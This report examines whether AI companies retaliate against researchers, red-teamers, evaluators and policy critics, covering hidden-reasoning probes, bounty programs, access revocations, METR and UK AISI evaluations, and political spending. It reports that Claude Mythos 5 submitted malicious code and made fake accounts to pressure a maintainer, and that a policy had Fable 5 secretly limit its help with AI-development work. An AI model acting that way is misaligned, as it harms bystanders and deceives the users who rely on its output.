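In September 2024 OpenAI released o1, a model that works through a problem step by step before it answers. ChatGPT showed users a filtered version of these steps, written by a second model, and hid the original. When some people tried to get o1 to reveal the original, OpenAI emailed them to tell them to stop and warn that further violations "may result in loss of access" to the model, according to eDiscovery Today's *OpenAI Has Threatened to Ban Users Who Probe ChatGPT o1* (2024).

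Marco Figueroa, who managed Mozilla programs that pay people to find flaws in AI systems, received one of these emails. So did users who were only curious, some of whom said they had just asked ChatGPT about its reasoning. OpenAI had said it was hiding the model's reasoning steps partly to protect its competitive advantage and partly to keep an unaltered record for monitoring the model.

The best evidence that the warnings weren't retaliation is that OpenAI sent them to people who had typed certain things, whether or not those people had ever criticized the company. The rule could still keep critics from learning something important, such as whether the summary on the screen matched the model's actual reasoning.

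OpenAI now pays for some reports of the same kind through its Safety Bug Bounty, which opened in March 2026 and covers safety problems that don't count as ordinary security flaws (OpenAI, 2026). Eligible problems include outputs that reveal proprietary information about a model's reasoning. The public program excludes jailbreaks, which are ways to make a model ignore its restrictions, though OpenAI says it sometimes runs private jailbreak programs for particular dangers such as biological weapons.

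A bounty can also restrict what a researcher says. Adam Uzonyi received $2,000 for reporting a privacy flaw in ChatGPT. In July 2026, he wrote in *Cross-Tenant Context Isolation Failure in ChatGPT* (Uzonyi, 2026) that OpenAI had not approved the full account for publication because it was still analyzing the fix. A company may have a sound reason to ask for such a delay, and nothing in his account suggests that OpenAI was punishing him.

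### Security researchers since 2025

Most of the recent complaints are about blocked requests rather than closed accounts. As models became good at finding and exploiting software flaws, companies added filters to block hacking requests, and these often stop people whose job is to defend computers.

Anthropic blocked requests for work with almost no legitimate use, such as writing ransomware, which locks a victim's files until they pay. It also blocked requests for work that defenders do too, such as checking whether an attacker could exploit a flaw, but let people apply for an exemption for that work.

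PiunikaWeb (2026) reported in April that Claude was cutting off security researchers in the middle of their work. If anything earlier in a conversation had triggered the filter, Claude could reject even a harmless follow-up, and the researcher had to start again. SC Media counted more than 30 complaints that month about blocks on seemingly innocent material, including biology research and cybersecurity lessons. The filter still stopped some users who had an approved exemption. These filters affect critics and loyal customers alike, so they look like ordinary business conduct, but they can still prevent researchers from finishing tests and publishing the results.

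A hidden restriction is worse than a visible one because a researcher who gets a poor answer can't tell whether the model is incapable or restricted, so her published results could be wrong. When Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 in June 2026, it wrote in the documentation that the model would identify requests aimed at developing advanced language models and limit its usefulness without telling the user. Fortune (2026) reported that after an outcry, Anthropic said it would make the restriction visible. *Anthropic Walks Back Policy That Could Have 'Sabotaged' AI Researchers Using Claude* (Willison, 2026) quotes the company's apology for making "the wrong tradeoff". The policy applied to a type of request, and there is no sign that Anthropic aimed it at critics.

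Anthropic now relies more on vetting. Its *Cyber Verification Program* (2026) offers three levels of access to security professionals who prove their identity and describe their work. Independent researchers can apply only for the lowest, Defense Access. The next level, Red Team Access, is for organizations, and the highest requires a review with the US government. Anthropic aims to answer within seven business days, and it "may review, narrow, or withdraw" access.

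Helton, in *I'm Sorry Dave, This Request Triggered Restrictions On Violative Cyber Content*, compares this vetting to the identity checks banks carry out before opening an account. The comparison explains why a company would want to know who is asking, but that knowledge can also be used against critics. An automatic filter usually has no information about whether the user wrote a hostile article last week, but an employee deciding whether to renew a named researcher's access can easily look it up. Vetting will probably reduce the number of testers who lose access by accident and make it easier to exclude one on purpose.

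### How many suspended critics would be too many

A single suspension seldom shows why the company acted, but a large enough number of suspensions might. Suppose 200 people test a company's model with similar requests, 50 of them publish criticism of the company, and the company suspends 30 of the 200.

Suppose 50 of a company's 200 testers have criticized it, and the company suspends 30 testers. If criticism makes no difference, about seven or eight of those suspended should be critics. If 20 are critics, the company has suspended 40 percent of the critics but only about 7 percent of the other testers. Chance alone would produce a gap that large less than once in a million times. Eleven suspended critics would be weak evidence of retaliation, because chance produces eleven or more about 9 percent of the time.

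Even 20 suspended critics would not prove retaliation, because the critics may have tested differently. Suppose that 40 of the 200 researchers are heavy testers, who send thousands of requests, and that 30 of these 40 are critics, since people who test more find more to write about. An automatic filter that ignores criticism suspends 24 of the 40 heavy testers and 6 of the 160 light ones. On average, it will suspend 18 of the 30 critics who test heavily and about one of the 20 who don't, so critics will account for about 19 of the 30 suspensions. A fair comparison would be between critics and other researchers who test just as heavily.

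Some people start criticizing a company because it suspended them, so counting those suspensions as retaliation would make the company look vindictive when it was only careless.

To do this properly, an investigator would need the following for every tester, including those who kept their accounts:

- how many requests the company's systems flagged, and for what;
- the dates of any publication, warning and suspension;
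- whether software or an employee made the decision, and whether that employee knew about the criticism;
- the result of any appeal.

The researchers know when they published and can save the notices they received, but the company holds nearly all the other evidence. Its published totals don't help much because they don't show which users were testing the model or had criticized the company. Appeal records would be especially useful, since an employee who reviews an appeal may learn who the user is. If a company restored the accounts of a tenth of all users who appealed but almost none of the critics with similar records, a filter would be a poor explanation for the difference.

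An independent auditor could make the comparison without publishing anyone's name. A court could also order a company to hand over the records in discovery, but a researcher would first need a legal claim strong enough to reach that stage, and someone who broke the terms of service often has none.

### Safe harbor proposals

Longpre and colleagues proposed two promises that companies could make to researchers. One is a legal safe harbor, in which a company would agree not to sue people who test its models in good faith. It would waive the terms of service that forbid their research and treat their testing as authorized under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act. They considered lawsuits a real danger because OpenAI had already accused The New York Times of hacking after the newspaper tested ChatGPT to gather evidence for its copyright suit.

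A technical safe harbor would protect the account itself. The company would make reasonable efforts not to penalize researchers, offer them an open appeals process, and restore accounts it had closed unfairly. It would also promise not to restrict research on the grounds that the results might hurt the company, which is the commitment closest to a ban on retaliation.

In return, researchers would have to report flaws promptly, protect other users' data, and usually keep the details confidential for an agreed period, often 90 days. So that the company would not be the only judge of their good faith, a university or another trusted body could approve researchers before they began, or researchers could register their plans in advance and appeal any suspension to an independent reviewer. Longpre, Kapoor and colleagues wrote in *A safe harbor for AI evaluation and red teaming* that hundreds of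 researchers had signed an open letter in support.

Companies worry that criminals would pose as researchers, and that even honest testers might expose trade secrets or dangerous information. Reviewing applications also takes staff time. Proponents of the technical safe harbor accept that telling good faith from bad is the hard part. They answer that protection would depend on what a researcher did, so a company could still act against someone who misused the access. That works better for tests involving offensive text than for tests involving biological weapons, where a company may not want to wait to see what a tester does with the answer.

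OpenAI made the first concession. In January 2024, after reading a draft of the paper, it extended its existing safe harbor to "academic model safety research", though the researchers found the limits unclear. *Safeguarding Third-Party AI Research* (Klyman, Longpre and colleagues, 2025) still found no major developer that offered comprehensive protection.

### The Copyright Office, HackerOne and the European code

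Researchers also petitioned the US government in 2023 to exempt research into bias in generative AI from Section 1201 of the Digital Millennium Copyright Act, which forbids people to get around technical locks on copyrighted works, including software. The government grants exemptions every three years, and it had already granted one for security research.

The Copyright Office advised against this exemption in October 2024, and the Librarian of Congress, who makes the final decision, followed its advice. The office took the researchers' concerns seriously but concluded that their difficulties came mainly from the companies' control over their own platforms rather than from section 1201. An exemption would not have stopped a company from closing an account. The office's reasoning also suggests that much ordinary red teaming doesn't violate section 1201, which gives testers a little comfort.

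In January 2026, HackerOne, which runs bug bounty programs for other businesses, published the Good Faith AI Research Safe Harbor, a standard promise that any organization can adopt (HackerOne, 2026). An organization that adopts it authorizes good-faith testing of its AI systems and promises not to take legal action over that testing. According to CyberScoop, HackerOne's legal chief, Ilona Cohen, said the safe harbor built on the Justice Department's 2022 decision to stop prosecuting good-faith security research. It is unclear how many of the largest AI developers have adopted it. The promise not to take legal action also doesn't prevent a company from closing a researcher's account, which is what testers have mostly reported.

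The strongest commitment so far is in the *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, 2025), which sets out how companies can meet their duties under the EU's AI Act. Companies that sign its safety chapter promise to give independent evaluators free access to their most capable models. They also promise not to retaliate against those evaluators, by legal or technical means, for testing the models or publishing what they find. The evaluators must follow rules much like those in the 2024 proposal. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and xAI have signed the chapter, but Meta refused.

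Industry lobbyists had objected that an earlier draft required far more outside access than companies normally gave even to evaluators they had picked themselves. The final version lets companies choose evaluators by criteria they publish. It probably doesn't protect testers who sign up as ordinary customers, as Southen and Boucher did.

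## Withdrawal of model access from organizations

A tester who loses an ordinary account can sometimes open another, as Reid Southen did at Midjourney, but an organization that examines unreleased models can't regain access this way. It may also need things that customers don't get, such as a version without safety filters or an interview with the engineers who trained the model.

### Four ways to go without access

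Suppose a company gives an evaluator six weeks with each new model, and the evaluator publishes a report that embarrasses the company. The company could revoke access partway through the next test, or let that test finish and not renew the arrangement for the following model. It could also reduce access, perhaps to five days or to only the version with the filters on. If a second evaluator that has never had access publishes a similar report and asks to test the next model, the company could withhold access.

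Outsiders usually learn of a withdrawal only when a company revokes access, not when it lets an arrangement lapse. A revocation interrupts work on a particular day and gives the people who lose access a reason to complain. After a lapse, there may be no single event to notice, and the evaluator may not talk about it. In a post on how it protects confidential information, METR (2026) lists nonpublic access and its relationships with AI labs among the things its confidentiality policy covers. An organization with such a policy might tell nobody that a company had stopped inviting it.

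Readers can detect a cut if the evaluator publishes the terms of its access. METR (2026) reported that it had ten business days of access through Anthropic's API for its September 2026 test of Claude Opus 5.5. If METR got four days next time, readers could see the drop. To judge whether it was retaliation, they would also need to know how much time other evaluators got, because a company in a hurry to release a model might cut everyone's time.

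A refusal to grant access at all is the hardest case to interpret, because AI companies work closely with only a few evaluators and turn down or ignore the rest, most of whom have never criticized them.

### The known revocations

Six decisions to withdraw model access made since late 2024 are public. The table includes OpenAI's notice to Cursor, although it falls somewhere between revoking a contract and declining to continue it.

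| Date | Who lost access | Company | Reason given or reported | Group |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| November 2024 | Artists testing Sora | OpenAI | Some of them had shared their access with the public | Breach of terms, together with criticism |
| June 2025 | Windsurf, a coding tool | Anthropic | OpenAI was reportedly about to buy it | Competition |
| August 2025 | OpenAI | Anthropic | Its engineers used Claude while preparing GPT-5 | Breach of terms and competition |
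| January 2026 | xAI | Anthropic | Its engineers used Claude to help build a rival product | Breach of terms and competition |
| June 2026 | All customers of Fable 5 and Mythos 5 | Anthropic | A US national security order | Safety |
| August 2026 (notice) | Cursor, a coding tool | OpenAI | It didn't trust Cursor's new owner, SpaceX | Competition and alleged breach of terms |

Criticism played a visible part in one of the six, the Sora pause, and probably didn't cause that one.

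Before releasing its video generator Sora, OpenAI invited hundreds of artists to try it. In November 2024 some of them put a tool on Hugging Face that let anyone make videos with Sora. In an open letter, they accused OpenAI of using artists for unpaid testing and publicity. Within hours OpenAI paused access for all early testers. It said taking part had always been voluntary.

The protest and the leak happened together, so the timing can't show which of them OpenAI was reacting to. But OpenAI also cut off artists who had not joined the protest, and almost any company would act quickly if strangers were using its unreleased product. The pause therefore shows no sign of retaliation. If OpenAI later readmitted the other artists but kept out those who had signed the letter, that would be a separate act and much harder to explain innocently. It isn't publicly known whether OpenAI did this.

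The commercial cutoffs have little to do with criticism. Nobody had accused Windsurf of breaking a rule, but Anthropic gave it less than five days' notice before cutting its access to Claude, according to The State of AI. Anthropic co-founder Jared Kaplan explained that it would be odd for the company to sell Claude to OpenAI.

OpenAI itself lost access to Claude that August. Crouse (2025) reports in *Claude API Controversy* that Anthropic accused OpenAI's technical staff of using its coding tools ahead of the launch of GPT-5. Anthropic's terms forbid customers from using Claude to build competing products or train competing models. OpenAI replied that it had only been comparing Claude with its own models, which it called standard industry practice.

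Anthropic said it would still let OpenAI use the API for benchmarking and safety evaluations. This is good evidence that it didn't restrict OpenAI's coding access to stop it from publishing embarrassing findings about Claude, since those findings would come from the tests it still allowed.

In January 2026 Anthropic blocked xAI, whose engineers had been using Claude through Cursor. VentureBeat attributes the block to the same contract term, which prohibits building competing products. According to Storyboard18, an xAI co-founder told staff in an email that the policy applied to all of Anthropic's major competitors. The co-founder had no reason to make Anthropic look fair, so the email is decent evidence that xAI was treated like other rivals. A nonprofit that tests models but doesn't build them could hardly break this rule, so the rule would be a poor excuse for blocking one.

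The June 2026 suspension belongs in the safety category, though Anthropic didn't choose it. Three days after the public launch of Fable 5, the US government barred all foreign nationals, including those employed by Anthropic, from using that model and Mythos 5. The Korea Times' *Anthropic cuts access to AI models over US 'national security' order* (2026) quotes the company as saying it had to disable both models for every customer to comply. Independent testers lost access along with everyone else.

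Cursor is the least clear-cut case, because its new owner is controlled by Elon Musk, one of OpenAI's loudest critics. SpaceX bought Cursor's maker, Anysphere, in August 2026 for $60 billion. Two weeks later, OpenAI invoked a clause that let it end the contract after a change of ownership, Forkast reports. It proposed to shut off access on November 12, giving the longest notice the contract allowed, according to The AI Downside's *OpenAI Is Cutting Cursor Off From Its Models* (2026). OpenAI said it could not be confident that SpaceX would follow its terms, and pointed out that Musk had admitted under oath that xAI had violated them.

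Anthropic made the opposite choice. Within hours of OpenAI's announcement, Anthropic co-founder Tom Brown said his company would add computing power to support Claude inside Cursor. So a customer doesn't automatically lose access when a competitor owns it, and OpenAI's distrust of Musk must explain some of the difference. His years of attacks on OpenAI may have contributed to that distrust. But admitted violations are enough to explain why OpenAI would not want him as a customer, and OpenAI had served Cursor without trouble until he owned it.

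### Evaluators that published damaging findings

METR would have been an obvious target in 2026 if companies punished evaluators for bad news. It reviewed the part of Anthropic's February risk report on its models that covered automated research, the danger that AI systems take over the work of improving AI. In May, METR (2026) wrote that the report did not adequately support its conclusion that this risk was very low. It objected to a small staff survey that Anthropic had relied on, and found that Anthropic had counted one missing answer as a "no". METR still agreed with the conclusion, based on other evidence.

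Anthropic then gave METR more access. From August 12 to October 29, it shared internal training data and benchmark scores for unreleased models, and let METR talk to its researchers, according to *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026). Anthropic could turn down individual requests, and METR neither asked for nor received the unreleased models themselves. On October 15, Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced that a METR team would get access similar to an employee's. *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (EconoTimes, 2026) reports that six METR staff moved into Anthropic's offices, with company equipment.

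Three weeks later, METR published its most embarrassing findings for Anthropic. In August, Anthropic had told the public that AI was speeding up its research "but not yet by a factor of 2". In the private version of the same report, it had said the overall speedup was plausibly greater than that. According to Brinsa, METR calculated a figure of 1.97 from one of Anthropic's own indicators and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two".

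METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the catastrophic risk from the company's July models was low, but found it plausible that they had already crossed the company's early warning threshold. Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR, went further and thought that Anthropic had crossed the line for "dramatic acceleration", in a post quoted in Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (2026). General news outlets also covered the finding, including Scripps News in *Anthropic is reportedly rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (2026).

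Anthropic's public reply was mild. Sam McCandlish, the co-founder who oversees its safety policy, wrote that many of METR's conclusions matched his own. Nobody has reported that METR lost any access.

One month is too short to rule out a quiet non-renewal, though, and Anthropic had other reasons to keep METR. In September it had publicly committed to stronger outside assessment and signed a White House accord in which companies promised to work with independent evaluators. Cutting off the best-known evaluator in November would have drawn press coverage, a protection that an unknown five-person group would not have had.

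In October 2026, the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, published findings that were worse for Anthropic. *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident* describes a July test in which Claude Mythos 5 submitted malicious code to a real software project and created fake accounts to pressure its maintainer. The institute said no harm resulted. When it replayed the scenario, telling the model that the target was a real and unrelated person didn't make attacks less frequent.

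Anthropic accepted the finding. In its own report that month, *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident*, it called the model's conduct "a severe form of dishonesty". There is no public sign that it restricted the institute's access afterwards. But a company would be reluctant to cut off a government's testing body, and both sides had an interest in explaining what had gone wrong. The incident also embarrassed the institute, which had run the test with internet access on and the model's cyber safeguards off.

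In one comparable case, OpenAI invited METR to work inside the company less than three months after METR's report on the Hugging Face break-in, even though it had dismissed METR's contact at OpenAI.

### Cathedral's break-in at Anthropic

Former members of Elon Musk's Department of Government Efficiency founded Cathedral, a cybersecurity startup, in 2026. In October, it said its AI agents had entered Anthropic's internal systems in less than 12 hours. *Elon Musk-Linked Startup Says Its AI Agents Hacked Anthropic in Just Hours* (Tangermann, 2026) reports that the agents got in through business software made by other companies and reached meeting transcripts, salary details and staff messages. Anthropic said its monitoring had flagged some of the activity before Cathedral reported it, and that it shut off Cathedral's access the same day.

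Cathedral lost access to Anthropic's internal systems, but nobody has reported that it lost the use of Claude. Shutting it out was ordinary business conduct. Any company would lock out an intruder, even a friendly one, without waiting for it to finish its report.

Anthropic's later statements about Cathedral, which had been working under its bug bounty program, are harder to judge. According to 凤凰网's *前DOGE成员创办的AI初创公司称不到12小时攻破Anthropic内部系统* (2026), a Chinese account of a Washington Post report, Anthropic complained that Cathedral had exaggerated the break-in's national security implications, had not fully followed the program's rules, and had not truthfully disclosed everything it did inside Anthropic's systems. Cathedral answered that it had kept its access to data to the absolute minimum, in line with good practice in security research.

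The first complaint is a rebuttal, and Cathedral had a motive to exaggerate because it sells security tools to companies and government agencies, and investors have valued it at $1.4 billion. The other two complaints could do more damage, because a bounty program usually protects researchers only while they follow its rules. A researcher who breaks them may have no permission to be in the system.

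Cathedral may have been right about the flaw even if it broke the rules. Alex Stamos, the security chief of the coding company Cognition, reviewed the findings at the newspaper's invitation and said they revealed a significant problem. He said Anthropic could have managed its outside software better, though he thought every company struggled with this.

Anthropic hasn't published how it has treated researchers who broke the program's rules in a similar way but reported their findings quietly, so its accusation that Cathedral broke the rules is ambiguous. The accusation would look like a response to the publicity if Anthropic thanked and paid those researchers, and routine if it turned them away as well.

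### What a short list of revocations leaves out

A company that can change a report before publication has less reason to retaliate over it afterwards. METR worked for Anthropic under several sets of terms in the autumn of 2026. For the Opus 5.5 evaluation, METR drafted a summary, Anthropic could review and edit it, and METR approved the final text. Under an older agreement, Anthropic could veto or redact METR's review of the August risk report's section on misalignment, in which models pursue aims their developers didn't intend. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) report in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* that Anthropic did neither, and that they made only minor changes after its comments and kept their conclusions.

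Under the October terms, Anthropic has no veto, but it can require METR to remove information in categories agreed beforehand, and it decides what falls into them. Anthropic used this right heavily in November. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) reports that METR could share its main conclusions freely but that Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Anthropic said the redactions were meant to keep other developers from speeding up. This is believable because details of how a company trains its models are valuable to rivals, and Anthropic did not remove the conclusion that embarrassed it.

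METR had negotiated the right to tell readers when a company had redacted something important, so its silence about redactions is informative. Other evaluators may not have this right, and Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) acknowledges that there are no standards yet for how evaluators inside a company should report what they find. If a company vetoed criticism under a secret contract, there would be no published criticism or revocation of access for outsiders to count.

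Evaluators may also soften or drop a finding without anyone asking. METR was not paid for its Opus 5.5 evaluation, but it still needs access to do its work. A commercial evaluator risks losing both income and access. Accenture and Anthropic each expect to invest at least $1 billion in evaluation over five years, and Accenture also makes money by helping businesses adopt AI. This doesn't mean Accenture will hold back, but if it did, it would probably soften the wording of a paragraph long before Anthropic had any reason to withdraw access.

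Companies can also withdraw from an evaluation before it is finished. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI took part in the pilot study behind METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, on whether AI agents might escape their developers' control. Any of them could have withdrawn partway through for any reason. All four stayed, but an evaluator drafting a harsh passage about a company under those terms would know that the company could withdraw.

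### How much a clean record can prove

Even a record with no revocations would not rule out a meaningful risk of revocation. Suppose that in 20 episodes an evaluator published something damaging and the company did not revoke its access. If the chance of revocation in each episode were 5 percent, there would still be a 36 percent chance of seeing no revocations (0.95²⁰ ≈ 0.36).

The usual upper limit on *p* is the value at which a clean record would have only a 5 percent chance of occurring. For 20 clean episodes, solving (1 − *p*)²⁰ = 0.05 gives *p* = 1 − 0.05^(1/20), so the upper limit at 95 percent confidence is about 14 percent. With 50 clean episodes it falls to about 6 percent, and it would take 299 to get it below 1 percent. A simpler formula, three divided by the number of episodes, gives nearly the same limits.

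The calculation rests on four assumptions, and the real cases strain all of them.

- The chance of revocation is the same every time. In practice a government institute probably runs a smaller risk than a tiny nonprofit.
- The episodes are independent. If the 20 came from five long relationships, and each company had decided once and for all to put up with its evaluator, there would really be only five observations. The limit would be about 45 percent.
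- Outsiders hear of every revocation. If they heard of only half, the limit for 20 episodes would double to about 28 percent.
- The evaluators who published faced the same risk as the ones who didn't.

The last assumption is the most doubtful, because people who expect punishment are the most likely to keep quiet. Suppose that 100 evaluators have damaging findings. Sixty are on good terms with the company, face a 2 percent risk of losing access if they publish, and do so. The other 40 would face a 30 percent risk and say nothing. There is roughly a 30 percent chance that none of the 60 loses access. An outsider who saw 60 publications and no withdrawals would calculate an upper limit of about 5 percent on the risk. Yet the average risk across all 100 is 13 percent, and the risk for the silent 40 is six times the outsider's limit.

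The limit also covers only revocations, so a company could invite none of the 60 back the following year and the record would still show no revocations.

The actual record has four episodes, far fewer than 20: METR's reviews of Anthropic in May and November, its August report on OpenAI, and the UK institute's October report. Four episodes would put the upper limit at about 53 percent even if they were independent, which they aren't, since METR wrote three of the reports and three concerned Anthropic. There are surely more episodes that nobody has collected. Evaluators could make the count far more useful by publishing, for each new model, whether the company offered them access, for how long, and whether it could change what they wrote.

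## Public accusations, complaints, political spending and refusal to engage

A company can also pressure critics who need nothing from it, such as Encode or a state legislator. It can publicly claim that a rival pays them, report them to a regulator, spend money to defeat them in elections, or refuse to talk to them. Companies, unions and charities routinely do these things to their opponents, nearly always legally.

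| Form of pressure | Ordinary conduct it resembles | What would tip it into retaliation |
|---|---|---|
| Claiming that a rival funds the critic | Answering an argument and pointing out a conflict of interest | The company doesn't believe the claim, or takes it to the critic's donors or employer without evidence |
| Complaining to a regulator | Reporting a suspected violation | The company overlooks the same violation by its allies, or drops the matter once the critic goes quiet |
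| Spending on elections | Opposing a candidate who would vote for laws the spender dislikes | The target isn't running for anything, or the spender wants to frighten other critics |
| Refusing to engage | Choosing among more requests than anyone could accept | The company cuts off one critic from something it gives to others in the same position |

### Claims that competitors fund the critics

In May 2025, OpenAI (2025) wrote to California's attorney general that positions taken by opponents of its restructuring "echo those of OpenAI's competitors". On a call with nonprofits that opposed the plan, a company representative suggested that the groups were "funded by our competitors" and asked them to "reveal themselves", according to Gizmodo. OpenAI's lawyer Ann O'Leary also wrote that the Coalition for AI Nonprofit Integrity (CANI) was repeating arguments Musk had made in court.

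The similarity between the groups' arguments and Musk's is almost no evidence that he funded them. If a sincere opponent of the restructuring and a group secretly paid by Musk each have a 90 percent chance of arguing that OpenAI was giving away charitable assets, hearing that argument doesn't help OpenAI distinguish between them. The other public evidence was also thin, consisting mainly of Encode's amicus brief, the house owned by Tesla Place, LLC, and the groups' reluctance to name their donors, which most American charities share.

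The groups denied the accusation. Encode's founder, Sneha Revanur, called any suggestion that the group had other motives "false and a distraction", The Decoder reported. CANI denied that Musk financed it. Tyler Johnston of the Midas Project said he would have answered a question about Musk's money with "man I wish". In October 2025, after some of these denials, Jason Kwon still wanted to know whether Encode was working with someone who had a commercial interest in harming OpenAI, according to Fortune (2025).

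No public evidence has since emerged that Musk or any other competitor paid one of the seven subpoenaed groups to oppose the restructuring. The trial didn't test the question. Musk gave the Future of Life Institute $10 million for research in 2015, but both sides announced the gift at the time, and it is weak evidence of a secret campaign in 2025. The denials aren't proven either, because the public can't see most charities' donor lists. Still, OpenAI made the accusation and has since been through discovery and a trial against Musk. It would have had good reason to publicize any payment it found, though a court order could have kept the evidence confidential.

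Companies sometimes hide behind advocacy groups, as OpenAI has done, so the question itself was fair. Futurism's *Open Secrets* describes how OpenAI recruited child-safety groups to a coalition without making its role clear. Josh Golin, who runs the nonprofit FairPlay for Kids, declined to join after he learned of OpenAI's involvement.

The usual test of cause doesn't help much here. OpenAI would almost certainly not have accused these groups of working for a competitor if they had never opposed it, but any rebuttal is a response to opposition. It matters more whether OpenAI believed the claim. It probably believed Musk was involved in some way, since it spent months demanding records from him and his associates. Repeating the claim after denials, with no better evidence, was unfair to small groups that depend on donations. The accusations are ambiguous as retaliation, and the version on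 the call was the worst because it accused a whole group of organizations at once.

### Complaints to California's political watchdog

In July 2025, OpenAI filed a complaint against CANI with the California Fair Political Practices Commission, which enforces the state's lobbying and campaign-finance laws. The complaint accused CANI of violating the lobbying rules and hiding ties to Musk, according to ChainCatcher's *OpenAI accuses a nonprofit organization in California of having ties to Musk* (2025). OpenAI had already tried to subpoena the group, NewsTalk 98.7's *OpenAI Accuses Nonprofit of Violating Lobbying Laws, Ties to Musk* reported.

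According to its *2025 Annual Report*, the California Fair Political Practices Commission investigates a complaint only if it has enough information to believe that someone broke the law, and it can close a case with a letter finding no violation. It is unclear whether or how the commission resolved OpenAI's complaint. A finding of no violation would embarrass OpenAI but would not show that the company had complained in bad faith.

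OpenAI's stated reason fits this complaint better than most of the subpoenas. Lobbying laws are meant to show the public who is paying to influence legislation, and CANI had supported AB 501, the bill that might have barred OpenAI's restructuring. CANI was also unusually secretive about who was behind it. And the commission's staff, unlike the recipient of a subpoena, can dismiss a weak complaint before it becomes much of a burden to anyone.

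The complaint's timing is odd because the bill had apparently been rewritten before July so that it no longer threatened OpenAI, and the complaint could not have helped to defeat it. OpenAI's motive is unclear. It may have wanted to weaken CANI in the remaining fight over the restructuring, get the information it had sought by subpoena, or simply have the law enforced.

OpenAI's second complaint had a more visible effect. It concerned Alexander Oldham, a Californian with no experience of political campaigns, who proposed two ballot measures that would have created state bodies to oversee AI companies. OpenAI looked into his background and found that his stepsister held a senior job at Anthropic. His mother was a friend of an entrepreneur who had lost a trademark case against OpenAI. The company asked the commission to investigate and questioned whether Oldham was connected to CANI, which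 was behind another measure filed on the same day.

Oldham said that he had written the proposals himself with help from chatbots, that he and his stepsister had not been close for 20 years, and that he had never heard of CANI. Anthropic said it had nothing to do with the proposals and opposed them. Oldham withdrew both proposals in February 2026 "due to threats and intimidation from primarily OpenAI", SFist (2026) reported.

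These coincidences were better grounds for suspicion than the name of a house. OpenAI also had an ordinary reason to examine any rival measure. According to Ballotpedia (2025), it had filed its own measure on chatbots and children in December, with a clause that would cancel other AI safety measures on the same ballot. It might well have investigated a rival measure's backer even if that person were a stranger who had never criticized it.

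But Oldham posed little threat. Qualifying a measure takes hundreds of thousands of signatures, which usually cost millions of dollars to collect, and he said he only wanted to raise awareness. A company that had found no sign of money behind him could have waited for the measures to fail. The complaint is ambiguous too, though it is one of the few acts in the record after which a named person publicly gave up and blamed the company.

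OpenAI has made such complaints about Musk as well as small groups. In April 2026 it asked the attorneys general of California and Delaware to investigate him for "improper and anti-competitive behavior", according to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Calls for Investigation Into Musk by California, Delaware* (2026). Musk is a poor comparison for judging whether OpenAI treats critics differently, since he has criticized it more than almost anyone. A much better comparison would be a group that concealed its funders while supporting OpenAI.

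### Who pays for Leading the Future

Leading the Future is a network of super PACs, political committees that can raise and spend unlimited money on elections as long as they don't coordinate with the candidates they support. Fortune (2025) reported that it started in August 2025 with plans to spend $100 million supporting politicians friendly to the AI industry.

Most of the known money comes from investors and executives. Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz, whose venture capital firm has invested in many AI companies, pledged $50 million, according to the Brennan Center, a law and policy institute. The Tech Oversight Project, a watchdog that opposes the network, says OpenAI president Greg Brockman and his wife, Anna, had given $25 million, about a third of what the network had raised by then.

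OpenAI says it has never given money to a super PAC or a candidate, and that employees who do so speak for themselves. The Brennan Center reports that Meta has pledged tens of millions of dollars of its own money to two other political groups.

OpenAI is less separate from Leading the Future than its statement suggests, because a company can help a political group without paying it. Chris Lehane, who runs OpenAI's global affairs, was among those who advised on setting up the network. Transformer's *OpenAI isn’t being consistently candid about Leading the Future* reports that people in AI policy believe he also picked one of its two leaders, Josh Vlasto. Neither OpenAI nor the network denied this when Transformer asked. The Tech Oversight Project calls the whole group Lehane's "brainchild", which goes further than the evidence. Because politics is Lehane's job at OpenAI, it is hard to treat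 his advice as a private activity, but giving it doesn't make him responsible for each of the group's targets.

OpenAI staff have objected to the network. They questioned Lehane about it at a meeting in May 2026, and some donated to its opponents. Revanur said the donations suggested that employees felt able to "criticize and even flatly oppose the actions of their leaders", according to the Center for Political Accountability (2026). None of the donors is known to have been punished for donating.

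### The campaign against Alex Bores

Bores, a Democratic New York state legislator, sponsored the RAISE Act, an AI safety bill, and promised to pursue similar laws in Congress. When he ran for a Manhattan seat in 2026, Leading the Future made him its main target. Its affiliate Think Big spent roughly $8 million against him, according to City & State (2026). Groups that favor AI regulation, including one that Anthropic backs, spent $19 million to help him.

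Bores lost the June 23 primary to Micah Lasher, 35 percent to 39. He told supporters that "some of the most powerful people on the planet" had decided "to make me an example", according to NOTUS's *Jerry Nadler’s Handpicked Successor Wins New York Primary*.

The spending may not have caused Bores's defeat. Lasher was the favorite and had $10 million in help from Michael Bloomberg, the city's former mayor. Nathan Calvin of Encode told Axios (*AI money finds resistance on the campaign trail*, 2026) that Bores had been polling in single digits until Leading the Future attacked him, and that the backlash brought him within a few thousand votes of winning. Calvin shares Bores's politics, but the attacks clearly brought Bores attention and money he would not otherwise have had.

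Opposing a candidate differs from most other ways of hurting a critic, because a candidate's past positions are the best guide to how he will vote. Newsday (2026) describes the network as "angered" by the candidate's legislation. Even if it was, it could also have expected him to write similar legislation in Congress, which would give a group that wants light regulation an ordinary reason to oppose him.

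Leading the Future isn't known to have campaigned against Lasher, who co-sponsored the RAISE Act and supports a pause on building data centers. After winning, he promised to pursue much the same AI policies as Bores. If the group only wanted another vote for light regulation, the $8 million was badly spent, since Lasher, the likely beneficiary, disagreed with it almost as much as Bores did.

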